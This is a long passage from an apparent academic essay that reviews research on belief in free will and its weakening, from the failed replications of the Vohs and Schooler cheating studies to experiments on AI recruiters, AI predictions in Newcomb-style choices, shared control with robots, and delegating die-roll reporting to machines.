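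In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested explanations that do apply to everyone. They told participants that a man had beaten someone to death and that treatment would almost certainly stop him from offending again, then asked how long he should stay in prison. Any further prison time would therefore serve mainly as retribution, which is punishment given because the offender deserves it. Students who had read popular articles about how the brain produces behavior recommended less prison time than students who had read about other science, although the articles did not mention free will. In another of the four studies, a passage that openly rejected free will cut the recommended time by about half, but experiments with such passages have their own problems.

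The last study compared students taking a university course in neuroscience with students taking one in geography. By the end of the course, the neuroscience students were less punitive. This may be the most relevant result for anyone who spends months talking about minds in technical terms, because a semester of lectures is much closer to ordinary exposure than a single article is. But the students chose their own courses, so another difference between the groups could explain the result.

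The drop in retribution also does not show that these students had stopped believing people are responsible for their actions. In the first study, people with weaker belief in free will were less retributive but no less willing to punish for practical purposes, such as deterring others. A person can think a murderer is fully responsible and still see no point in making him suffer.

### Why a mechanism need not excuse anyone

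Many philosophers think that people can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete mechanical explanation. *Compatibilism* is the view that people can act freely and be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine what they do. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey in which about 59% of philosophers accepted compatibilism or leaned toward it, and about 11% thought there is no free will.

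In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza defend a common version of compatibilism, on which a person is responsible when the process that led to the action responds to reasons. Suppose the man with the secret would have kept quiet if he had known that telling it would get his friend fired. Then his behavior depended on what he took to be a good reason, and he can answer for treating her trust as less important than a good story. Someone who blurts out the secret under anesthesia would have done so whatever was at stake. Both disclosures have causes in the brain, but only the first involves the speaker's judgment of what mattered.

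Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo make a related point about whether an AI system could be a person. Critics who say it couldn't, because it has been programmed, overlook that biology and upbringing also "program" human behavior. If being programmed were enough to rule out being a person, humans would not be persons either.

Opponents of compatibilism reply that responding to reasons is not enough for responsibility. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines scientists who manipulate a man's brain so that he weighs reasons selfishly and commits a murder. The man still responds to reasons, but most people would hesitate to blame him. Pereboom then asks why it should matter if ordinary causes, such as upbringing, produced the same selfishness. Compatibilists can answer that the scientists took over the man's agency, whereas an upbringing helps create it, or they can accept that he is to blame in both cases.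 The word "trained" raises the same problem, because it suggests that someone else chose what a person would care about.

Ordinary people seem to think both that determinism rules out moral responsibility and that it doesn't, depending on how the question is put. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described an imaginary universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. When they described a man in that universe who murders his wife and children to be with another woman, 72% said he was fully responsible. So people who agree in general that humans are machines might still blame a friend who told their secret.

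Nahmias and Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, offer an explanation for the first answer. They suspect that many people misunderstand determinism as *bypassing*, which means that a person's beliefs, wishes and decisions make no difference to what they do. Determinism claims something else, as two simple chains show:

Determinism: earlier causes → the person's reasons → the action

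Bypassing: earlier causes → the action

In the first chain, the man tells the secret because he wants to impress someone, and that desire also has causes. In the second, he would have told it no matter what he wanted. It makes sense to excuse him in the second case, but determinism describes only the first.

Nahmias and Murray gave 249 students descriptions of deterministic universes and asked whether people there could be free and responsible. They also asked whether what those people want, believe or decide affects what they do. The more strongly students agreed that it doesn't, a view called bypassing, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed to them, with a correlation of about −0.73. Most students who thought determinism ruled out responsibility had also misread it as implying bypassing.

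The correlation does not show which judgment came first. Rose and Nichols (2013) argue in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that people first decide that nobody makes real decisions in a deterministic universe, and conclude from this that decisions have no effect there. If they are right, explaining determinism more carefully would persuade fewer people than Nahmias and Murray hope.

How people describe the causes of a decision also affects whether they hold someone responsible for it. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007), Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran told some participants that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause people's decisions, and told others that chemical reactions and neural processes do. Participants were more willing to hold people responsible after the first description, although both were equally deterministic. Describing people in the vocabulary of language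 models could have the same effect as the chemical description, because "next-token prediction" mentions no desires or plans. This effect would not depend on determinism, since chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and a random choice gives no one more control.

Researchers could test this with the example of the man who told a secret. Some participants would read that he told it because he wanted to seem interesting, others that activity in his brain produced the words, and others that his mind completed a familiar pattern. Everyone would then rate how much he was to blame and say whether he would have kept quiet if he had wanted to. If the pattern-completion version lowered blame mainly among people who said he would have told it anyway, the vocabulary would be misleading people about what a mechanism implies. If it lowered blame just as much among people who said he would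 have kept quiet, bypassing could not be the explanation.

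## What happens when belief in free will is weakened

People who have just read a short text against free will say they believe in it slightly less than other people do. In 2008, two psychologists reported that such texts also make people more likely to cheat, but much larger experiments have not found this. None of this research involved AI, but it is relevant because someone who comes to see the mind as a program may also start to doubt that people choose freely, and the experiments tested how that doubt affects behavior.

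### What people mean by free will

*Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants from places including the United States, Singapore, India and Turkey. It concluded that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, think of free will mainly as the ability to choose according to their own goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from other constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people think free will also requires a soul, or a choice that earlier events did not determine.

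By this everyday standard, the man who told his friend's secret acted freely if he wanted to tell it and nobody forced him to. Finding out that his brain predicts words much as a language model does wouldn't change either of those facts.

But people also accept a more demanding definition of free will when researchers offer them one. In *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will* (Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2014), about 79% of 330 people agreed that free will is the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice, including the person's desires and beliefs, was exactly the same. A choice fully determined by earlier causes would not be free under this definition, so people who hold it have more reason to feel threatened by the idea that the mind is a machine.

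Some older questionnaires treated free will and determinism as opposites, so agreeing with one counted as rejecting the other. The Free Will Inventory, which Schooler and colleagues helped develop, scores them separately. Its main part has 15 statements, five each about free will, determinism and dualism (the idea that the mind is more than the physical brain). When the researchers tested it, scores for free will and determinism were unrelated. Another common questionnaire, the FAD-Plus, also scores the two separately, with statements such as "People have complete free will" and "Your genes determine your future". Persuading people that genes shape their behavior therefore may not weaken their belief in free will, so experimenters have to measure both beliefs.

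### The cheating experiments

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reports the best-known evidence that belief in free will affects behavior. In the first of its two experiments, 30 undergraduates read a passage from a book by the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick. One group read Crick's claim that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognize this. The other read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. Both groups then filled in a questionnaire about free will and did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer.

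The experimenter told the students that, because of a fault in the program, the correct answer would appear on the screen while they were working unless they pressed the space bar. They were asked to press it and solve each problem honestly. There was no fault, and the computer secretly counted how often they pressed the bar. Students who had read the passage against free will expressed weaker belief in free will and let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

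These effects are very large, with a d of about 0.9 for cheating and 1.2 for belief. The published averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 2.4 for cheating, not the 3.04 that Vohs and Schooler reported, although the difference between groups would be statistically significant either way. They also acknowledged that students could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage may have made them passive rather than dishonest.

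In the second experiment, with 122 students, cheating took some effort. One group spent 15 minutes considering 15 deterministic statements, including one that called people "biological computers" that are "programmed by the environment". This resembles the view of the mind that Capraro expects language models to spread. Other groups considered statements in favor of free will, or neutral facts about things like sugar cane.

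The students then worked on 15 problems from practice tests for graduate school, earning $1 per correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and left, telling them to mark their own answers, take their pay from an envelope of coins and shred their answer sheets. In two other groups, the experimenter marked the answers, which showed how many problems students solved when they couldn't cheat.

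Students who read the deterministic statements and paid themselves took about $10.50 each, according to an estimate from the published chart in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018), a critical review of the experiments. The other four groups averaged between $7.00 and $7.50.

Because the students shredded their answers and shared an envelope, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each group of two to five students had taken in total. One student who took a lot could have raised the average for the whole group. Their published analysis nevertheless treated all 119 usable participants as separate observations. In a corrected version, they used 72 observations. The overall difference among the five conditions was then just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Students in the deterministic condition still took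 significantly more than those in the other four conditions combined (p = 0.01).

Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall reported in 2009 that people who read statements against free will became less willing to help others and behaved more aggressively.

Schooler, Vohs and two philosophers later considered two explanations for such results. People who hear that nobody chooses freely may treat this as an excuse, or they may feel less able or motivated to control themselves. Only the first explanation would mean their view of responsibility had changed.

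To test the second explanation, the team had 63 people read a news article for or against free will, or a control essay, and then try not to think about a purple elephant. The article against free will slightly lowered stated belief in it, but its readers were no worse at suppressing the thought than readers of the article in favor. In another experiment, with 60 people, those who read the article against free will solved a similar number of arithmetic problems but took longer. Schooler and colleagues acknowledged that several of their studies had found no effect on behavior and that belief in free will was harder to change than they had expected.

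### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly repeated the experiment that used Crick's text. Zwaan (2013) tried it online with about 150 people and found no effect. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies, had planned to repeat the experiment with the envelope of coins. It switched to the Crick experiment because, according to an explanation quoted by Replication Index, correspondence with the original authors had revealed a smaller effect than the published one. It tested 58 people and found no significant difference in cheating (p = 0.44). An experiment of that size would miss a medium-sized effect about half the time, so this result alone is weak evidence against the effect.

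In the Open Science Collaboration's attempt, the text did not change belief in free will either. Perhaps Crick's argument was too hard to follow, or the questionnaire was unreliable. *Many Labs 5*, a replication by Buttrick and colleagues (2020), tested both possibilities with 621 people. Some followed a close copy of the original procedure, while others read a clearer text and answered a better questionnaire.

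The revisions made no difference. Across both versions, people who read arguments against free will differed from those who did not by 0.064 standard deviations in belief and 0.076 in cheating, and neither gap was significantly different from zero. The 95% confidence interval for cheating reached 0.22, so a small effect remains possible, but not one close to the original 0.9. People who expressed weaker belief in free will were also no more likely to cheat.

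The entry *The Value of Believing in Free Will* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists three failures, but two of them describe the same *Many Labs 5* data. It leaves out the largest set of attempts, five online studies that Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues reported in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). Some of their participants read Crick's text, and others considered statements like those in the second original experiment. The table gives the results of the main attempts. "Unchanged" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

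| Attempt | People | What they read | Belief in free will | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 58 | Crick | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| *Many Labs 5* | 621 | Crick or a clearer text | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, study 1 | 162 | Statements, 30 seconds each | Unchanged | Not measured |
| Study 2 | 283 | Crick | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Study 3 | 268 | Crick | Unchanged | Unchanged |
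| Study 4 | 804 | Statements, one minute each | Slightly weaker | Not measured |
| Study 5 | 982 | Statements | Slightly weaker | Unchanged |

Most of these attempts did not weaken belief in free will, so they cannot show whether weakening it leads to cheating. The first study in Nadelhoffer and colleagues' series also shows why belief in determinism and belief in free will should be measured on separate scales. After considering the statements, people agreed more with determinism (d = 0.54), but their belief in free will did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

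Only the last study, with 982 people, changed belief and measured cheating. Belief in free will fell by 0.15 standard deviations on the questionnaire and by about 7 points, or 0.29 standard deviations, on a slider from 0 to 100 for the statement "I have free will". Participants then took a 15-question test, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores. Those who had read a text against free will claimed an average of 9.88 correct answers, compared with 10.11 for the others.

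The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.65 fewer correct answers to 0.19 more, so the statements may have raised claimed scores by at most about a fifth of a question. In the original experiment, students took about $3 extra, the equivalent of three questions.

However, cheating in this test brought only a chance of a reward, because the $10 bonuses would go to the ten highest scorers, whereas the original students could take a dollar for every false answer. The study also had no group whose answers the researchers marked themselves. If hardly anyone in either group was cheating, the study was less likely to detect an effect of the statements. The result is strong evidence against a large, general effect, but weaker evidence about what happens when people are seriously tempted to cheat.

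### What 145 experiments show together

A 2022 meta-analysis co-authored by Schooler combined the results of 145 experiments that tried to change belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished work helps correct for journals' tendency to accept striking results over null ones.

On average, reading or watching material against free will lowered stated belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. The average effect on belief in free will was larger in published experiments (0.51) than in unpublished ones (0.23), but it was clearly above zero in both.

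The size of the effect depends partly on what the comparison group read. The gap in belief averaged 0.42 when that group read material in favor of free will, but only 0.18 when it read something neutral. The larger figure probably combines a fall in belief in one group with a rise in the other. Effects were smaller when researchers asked about free will at the end of the session (0.21) than when they asked right after the text (0.38), so the influence may fade within a single session.

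The texts also change other beliefs. In experiments that used the Free Will Inventory, belief in dualism fell at least as much as belief in free will. Even if a text did make people cheat, it might have done so by making them doubt the soul, or by confusing them with an unsettling argument.

Across experiments on cheating, helping, prejudice and similar behavior and attitudes, the texts increased antisocial responses by 0.33 standard deviations on average, but the smallest studies produced the largest effects. This is a typical sign of selective publication, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if the effect it measures happens to be large.

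Researchers can estimate how much this matters by fitting a line through the results:

effect size = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures how far a study's result is likely to differ from the true effect by chance, and it is smaller in larger studies. So a estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find, and b is how much the reported effect grows as the standard error increases. Here b was about 3, so a study with a standard error of 0.3 would report an effect about 0.6 larger than one with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate for a perfectly precise study was no higher than zero.

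The results for particular outcomes were similar. The average effect on cheating across eight experiments was 0.39, but its confidence interval, from −0.12 to 0.91, included zero. Punishment fell by an average of 0.15 across nine experiments, and that interval also included zero. Correcting for small studies removed both effects. So the earlier finding that students recommended less prison time after reading about the brain is weaker evidence of a general effect than it seems on its own.

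These corrections are unreliable with so few experiments, and they can hide a real effect. It may also be hard to detect any effect on behavior because the texts change belief so little. Suppose that lowering belief by one standard deviation increased cheating by 0.2. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 would then increase cheating by only:

0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058

Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The meta-analysis therefore gives no good evidence that these texts change behavior, but it cannot show that belief in free will has no influence on behavior.

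General belief in free will may also be the wrong thing to measure. Monroe, Brady and Malle reported in 2017 that this belief did not influence people's moral judgments, but that their view of whether the particular person had a choice did. This would fit the earlier finding that people excuse the inhabitants of an imaginary deterministic universe in general but blame a particular murderer who lives there.

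### Whether the change lasts

A changed belief could affect what people later want from AI only if it lasted beyond the laboratory visit. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) tested this in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the research plan before the researchers knew the results. In their first two experiments, people who had read a short text against free will still expressed weaker belief in it the next day. In the second, the difference was still present a week later.

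But participants who returned to answer more questions about free will could easily connect them with the text they had read. They might have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change, or wanted to seem consistent with their earlier answers. In a third experiment, the researchers made sure participants did not connect the later questions with the first session, and this time the text had no detectable effect on later beliefs.

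This suggests that the lasting change was at least partly a demand effect. Earlier online experiments indicated that such effects are usually small, but their participants had received hints about a single session. Asking people again about the unusual subject of a text they read the week before is a more obvious clue.

Another possible explanation is that recognizing the study reminded participants of Crick-like arguments that they found convincing but would not otherwise have thought about. In that case their answers were honest, but they did not carry the belief into unrelated parts of their lives. An influence on how people judge a friend or rate a chatbot's advice would have to work without such a reminder. The results do not rule out a small lasting effect, but they show that an ordinary follow-up survey could easily seem to find one when none exists.

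### Forgiving oneself and others

Most studies in this area test for harm, but weaker belief in free will might also make people more forgiving. *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*, an August 2026 article in Rationale by one of the researchers, describes two experiments conducted with Brock Bastian. In the first, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone. Those who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read material in favor of it. In the second, 262 people wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. Reading the arguments against free will made people more forgiving and less hateful toward that person.

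In both experiments, participants still agreed that the person who had caused the hurt was responsible and at fault. If this finding holds, people may soften their emotional response to wrongdoing without changing their view of who is responsible. The man who told the secret could say it was his fault and that he should be more careful, but stop hating himself for it. In the experiment with flattering chatbots, by contrast, users became more convinced that they had been in the right.

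The first result is harder to interpret because the comparison group read material in favor of free will. Reading that people choose freely may have made those participants harder on themselves, so the arguments against free will may not have made anyone more forgiving. A group that read something neutral would help settle this. Demand effects are also an obvious risk, because participants who read that nobody could have acted differently may guess that they are expected to forgive. The article gives no effect sizes and mentions no equivalence test for the responsibility ratings.

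The same researcher also surveyed 8,917 people in 44 countries about everyday wrongs such as lying and selfishness. Those who believed more strongly in free will thought wrongdoers deserved more punishment. The survey measured beliefs people already held instead of ones an experimenter had just tried to change, but it cannot show that believing in free will makes people harsher. In earlier studies, belief in free will was also correlated with religious and conservative views and with the belief that the world is just, and any of these might explain the difference.

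If belief in free will affects how much people want wrongdoers to suffer but not whom they hold responsible, it could change the tone that raters reward in a chatbot without changing the judgments of responsibility they accept. These experiments didn't test that possibility, because no one in them rated a chatbot's replies.

### From a short text to years of using AI

These experiments suggest that if a chatbot tells users free will is an illusion, some will express slightly weaker belief in free will for the rest of the conversation. The experiments give no good reason to expect those users to cheat more, or to hold the same view a month later. The 2008 experiments are therefore poor grounds for warning that machine metaphors will make people behave worse.

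However, reading a short text is an imperfect model of using AI for years. Crick argues directly against free will in his passage, while a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday usually does not mention the subject. If using AI changes what people believe about free will, it probably does so through habits, vocabulary or the experience of handing over decisions, and a reading experiment reproduces none of these. Being judged by software, such as an AI recruiter, differs from both reading an argument and using a chatbot.

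Two studies, with 599 participants in total, used an online driving game instead of a text. Players collected packages on an imaginary planet. Some could choose which packages to collect. For others, invisible walls blocked one of the roads, or the controls did nothing and the car followed a fixed route. Having less choice made players feel less in control and less responsible. In the first study, it also changed how they answered questions about the free will of the planet's inhabitants, but in the second, it did not change their belief in free will in general.

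Neither five minutes of driving nor reading a page of Crick is much like years of AI use, but the driving result suggests that people can feel less responsible during a task without changing their view of human nature. Similarly, a user might feel less in control of an AI-written report but think no differently about whether people in general choose freely. A study of AI that measured only belief in free will in general could miss this change.

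Repetition could matter too. In the meta-analysis, experiments that combined a text with a series of statements changed belief by 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for a text alone. But all the experiments that combined the two had a comparison group that read material supporting free will, which inflates the difference. Someone who hears people described as prediction machines every day might become convinced, or might get used to the idea and stop paying attention to it.

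In the registered report, participants stopped showing an effect when nothing connected the later questions with the original text. But people who use AI every day may be reminded of it all the time, at work and in the words their friends use, so an influence that depends on reminders could last as long as they do. This would still not be a stable change in belief, and it might disappear if the vocabulary went out of fashion.

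A better experiment would randomly assign people to use one of two equally helpful chatbots for several months. One would describe human decisions in terms of training and prediction, and the other in terms of reasons and desires. Afterward, a separate organization, without mentioning the chatbots, would ask participants about free will, have them judge cases, and give them a chance to cheat for money. Nadelhoffer and colleagues estimate from the small effects in their own data that researchers would need more than 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect even a change in belief.

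## How dealing with AI affects judgments of agency and responsibility

People who talk to an AI recruiter feel less in control than people who talk to a human one, and they express weaker belief in their own free will. But when a person and an AI make a mistake together, people put more of the responsibility on the person than they would if both partners were human. They do this even when they imagine being that person, so feeling less in control does not always mean accepting less blame.

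Suppose the man in the earlier example lets an AI assistant reply to his messages, and it tells someone his friend's secret. He may feel that he had no control over what it wrote, but still believe as firmly as before that people choose freely. He may also accept that the harm was his fault, because he chose to let software write on his behalf. The feeling of control concerns a particular action, belief in free will concerns what he or people in general can do, and blame concerns who should answer for the harm.

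### Interviews with an AI recruiter

*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in Italy on how people react when software assesses them for a job. In a pilot study, 128 people imagined applying to an invented company, half through an interview with a human resources manager and half by sending in a video of themselves for an AI to analyze. All then read that they had not got the job. The next study, with 225 people, used the same scenarios but told half of the participants that they had got the job.

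In the last study, 218 people had a text-chat interview of about 40 minutes with either a commercial recruiting program or a research assistant who followed the same script. At the end, everyone learned that their application had failed.

Participants in all three studies filled in three questionnaires. The first measured self-efficacy, here meaning how able they felt to pursue their goals and control events in the interview. The second measured how able they felt to experience 18 mental states during the interview, such as reasoning, planning and fear. The researchers treated low scores on this questionnaire as a sign of self-objectification, or seeing oneself as a thing for others to use. The third measured belief in personal free will, with statements such as "I have free will". The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, with the AI recruiter first and the human recruiter second.

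| What people rated | Imagined, 128 people | Imagined, 225 people | Real chat, 218 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 4.00 and 4.65 | 4.01 and 4.57 | 3.92 and 4.30 |
| Own mental states | 5.11 and 4.72 as published, probably reversed | No significant difference | 3.70 and 4.39 |
| Personal free will | 4.88 and 5.51 | 5.12 and 5.41 | 4.60 and 5.31 |

The differences in free-will belief were about d = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. These are at least as large as the average effect of texts that argue directly against free will, although the interviews did not mention free will. Whether applicants got the job made no significant difference, so disappointment at rejection does not seem to explain the result.

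The pilot study's figures for mental states contradict the scale. Low scores are supposed to indicate self-objectification, yet Gabbiadini and colleagues report a higher average for the AI group and describe that group as more self-objectified. Their own regression results suggest a misprint. People in the AI group scored 0.64 points lower on self-efficacy, and each point of self-efficacy went with 0.51 more points on mental states. At equal self-efficacy, the AI group scored a further 0.06 points lower. The total difference should therefore be:

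(−0.64 × 0.51) − 0.06 ≈ −0.39

The published averages differ by 0.39 in the opposite direction, so someone probably swapped them. With this corrected, the pilot study fits the researchers' conclusion, but the second study does not. It found no significant difference in mental states (p = 0.105), although the researchers write in their discussion that the type of recruiter influenced mental states.

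The imagined interviews differed in format as well as in who did the judging. Applicants talked with the human recruiter but sent the AI a recording, which gave them no chance to respond to questions or correct a bad impression. A one-way video might make people feel less in control even if a human watched it.

The chat study avoids that problem but has others. Of the 281 people who completed it, the researchers excluded 62 for failing a check on the experimental setup, which in the pilot study had asked whether the recruiter was a person or an AI. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. If some applicants found the program so natural that they took it for a person, excluding them would leave an AI group that had found it more mechanical. Repeating the analysis with those 62 people included would show how much the exclusions affected the results.

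Recruitment may also have affected the comparison. The researchers found some participants through snowball sampling, starting with the research assistants' personal contacts, who then suggested other people. Because research assistants also played the human recruiter, some applicants may have been chatting with someone they knew, or with a friend of a friend. That would make the human interview more comfortable than an ordinary one.

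Participants answered the free-will questions right after the interview, so a statement about choosing among one's options could easily have reminded them of it. Self-efficacy and free-will belief were strongly correlated in all three studies (0.71, 0.51 and 0.66), so the free-will questionnaire may partly have measured how constrained people had just felt. Earlier experiments give little reason to assume that such a change in belief lasts.

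Answers about free will also varied more after the AI chat (standard deviation 1.54) than after the human chat (0.84). This would happen if a minority reacted strongly and most people hardly reacted.

Gabbiadini and colleagues propose that an AI recruiter lowers people's self-efficacy, which makes them see themselves more as objects, which in turn weakens their belief in free will. Like Kim and McGill, they randomly assigned only the start of this sequence. In the chat study, about half of the fall in free-will belief did not pass through self-efficacy or self-objectification. They did not ask whom applicants blamed for the rejection. An applicant who felt powerless might blame herself less, or she might decide that she should have prepared better for a machine.

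### When an AI has already predicted the choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,305 people on how people choose when they think an AI knows what they will do. The experiments were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only box B. Box A always held $1. Before choosing, they read that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They did not know the prediction, and their choice could not change what was in box B.

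| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, taking both boxes pays $1 more. People who use *causal reasoning* consider only what their choice can bring about, so they take both. People who use *evidential reasoning* treat their choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If they trust it completely, they expect $3 for taking only box B and $1 for taking both. If the prediction has a probability p of being right, the expected payoffs on this reasoning are:

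Only B: 3p

Both: p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only box B then pays more if p is above two-thirds.

In the first experiment, 41% of people took only box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined what was in the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and about 15% with a random device. Exchanging a few messages with the AI beforehand made no difference. Across both experiments, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only box B, and so giving up the certain dollar, by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). That increase in the odds would raise a share of 17% to about 40%.

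The AI in these experiments made no real predictions, and participants had no information about its accuracy. In the second experiment, they estimated that it was right about 62% of the time. Evidential reasoning supports taking only box B when the estimate is above two-thirds, so even by that reasoning, the average participant should have taken both boxes. People who took only box B gave accuracy estimates similar to those of people who took both.

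Trust in the AI therefore cannot fully explain the choices. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they tend to act as they expected to. Some may have misunderstood the task or played along with its story. After all, 15% to 26% gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box and they had nothing to gain.

In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. In one group, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. The share of this group taking only box B fell but was still 31% in the last round, about twice the share who did so in the earlier experiment with a random device. Naito and Shirado conclude that an AI can influence people even after its predictions repeatedly fail.

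But the predictions were wrong only for people who took box B alone, and they may have had a practical reason to keep doing so. Nobody had told them that the AI would not learn from their choices, so giving up a dollar could have seemed like a way to teach it to predict "only B" and put $3 in the box next time. People in the comparison group made only one choice, so they had no such reason.

People do not seem to give AI special authority as a predictor. In another experiment, 303 people read everyday versions of the problem, including one about a job interview and one about a coupon for mobile data. They chose the equivalent of taking only box B in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. Concerns about the effect of predictive software should apply at least as much to predictions by human experts.

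Belief in free will or determinism had no detectable association with people's choices in the box experiments. A person can apparently believe in free will and still act as if an AI has already predicted their choice correctly. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take only box B, which makes ignorance of the technology a less plausible explanation for the effect.

### Seeing a prediction before choosing

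Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, showed people a prediction of their own generosity before they chose, whereas participants in the box experiments saw the prediction only afterwards. Each of 754 people decided how many of 200 points, worth £2, to give a stranger if the computer picked them as the giver. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as their age, income and religion to predict whether they would give up to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100. In tests on earlier decisions, the AI was right about 62% of the time.

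The researchers expected people to protect their belief in free will by acting against the AI's prediction. People who saw a prediction were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, but they gave less on average (31.5% of their points, compared with 35.8% among people who saw none).

One possible reason is that a range makes its lower end seem acceptable. Someone told they will give between 51 and 100 points can give 51 and still be as generous as the AI predicted. Among people who stayed within their predicted range, average giving fell from 47% to 41%, which fits this explanation. In an exploratory analysis, people who especially dislike pressure did go below their predicted range, by about 4 percentage points more than similar people who saw no prediction.

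A third group complicates both explanations. Its members read that a human expert had decided whether they would see the AI's prediction. Those told they would not see it because the expert had found the tool unhelpful gave only about 29%. They may have been annoyed at missing out, or the mention of an expert may have affected them in some other way. Because they gave less without seeing a prediction, the experiment is weak evidence that being predicted makes people less generous. Gorny and colleagues measured belief in free will only as a control variable, so they did not test whether predictions weakened it.

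### Sharing control with a machine

Working alongside a robot can make people feel less responsible for an outcome, in the narrow sense that they feel less control over it. Psychologists call this feeling of control the sense of agency. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, tested this effect with a game in which a balloon on a screen inflated toward a pin. Players could tap a cube to stop the balloon. They lost fewer points the longer they waited to stop it, but lost the most if it burst.

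In the first experiment, 30 people played some rounds alone and others with Cozmo, a small robot that had its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the player lost nothing. After each round, players rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 8. Even when they had stopped the balloon themselves, they reported less control if Cozmo could have acted than if they played alone. They were not confused about who had stopped the balloon, because a light showed them.

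The researchers then replaced the robot with an air pump that could affect the balloon in the same way but did not seem to act on purpose. The pump did not reduce players' sense of control. In a third experiment, a robot and a human partner reduced it by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues think players keep track of what a partner might do, which interferes with planning their own actions. A robot and a pump also look and move differently, so the comparison cannot show that perceived intention is the only thing that matters.

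The robot's effect may therefore have little to do with its being a machine, since a human partner has the same effect. The game comes from research on *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less responsible because others could have acted, but the players rated how much control they had, not how much they were to blame. The two can differ, since a driver whose passenger could have grabbed the wheel may feel less in control of a crash and still know that it was her fault.

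Attributing intentions to a robot can also extend people's sense of agency beyond their own actions. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022), participants judged the timing of their own actions and those of iCub, a humanoid robot. Distortions in these judgments are a common indirect measure of the sense of agency. By this measure, participants felt some agency over the robot's actions, and more if they tended to attribute intentions to robots. *When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing a robot as intentional also affects the sense of *joint agency*, the feeling that "we" did something together. An AI partner could make someone feel less in control individually but more involved in what the pair achieves.

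*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. The users most often reported a gain in agency, meaning a greater ability to shape their own lives. One woman thought that using AI to write emails and prepare for meetings had earned her more respect and higher pay, and a father felt better able to question the specialists treating his autistic son.

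This is compatible with the balloon game, because Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean a general sense of capability, which they distinguish from the feeling of controlling a particular action. A manager may have little control over how each employee writes a letter but still get more done by having employees. Users also tolerated failures of control. One asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation, learned ten hours before the meeting that it could not, and kept using it because she thought it had helped her so much overall.

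The study has no comparison group, and people who found that chatbots made them less capable had probably stopped using them daily. Several researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot. The researchers do distinguish between feeling capable and being capable, and many participants worried about the difference. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains, but they may also have had the most reason to see a chatbot as a lifeline.

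### Letting a machine cheat

Delegating a task to a machine can change what people are willing to do. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it. Among those who used the machine, honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it.

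| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
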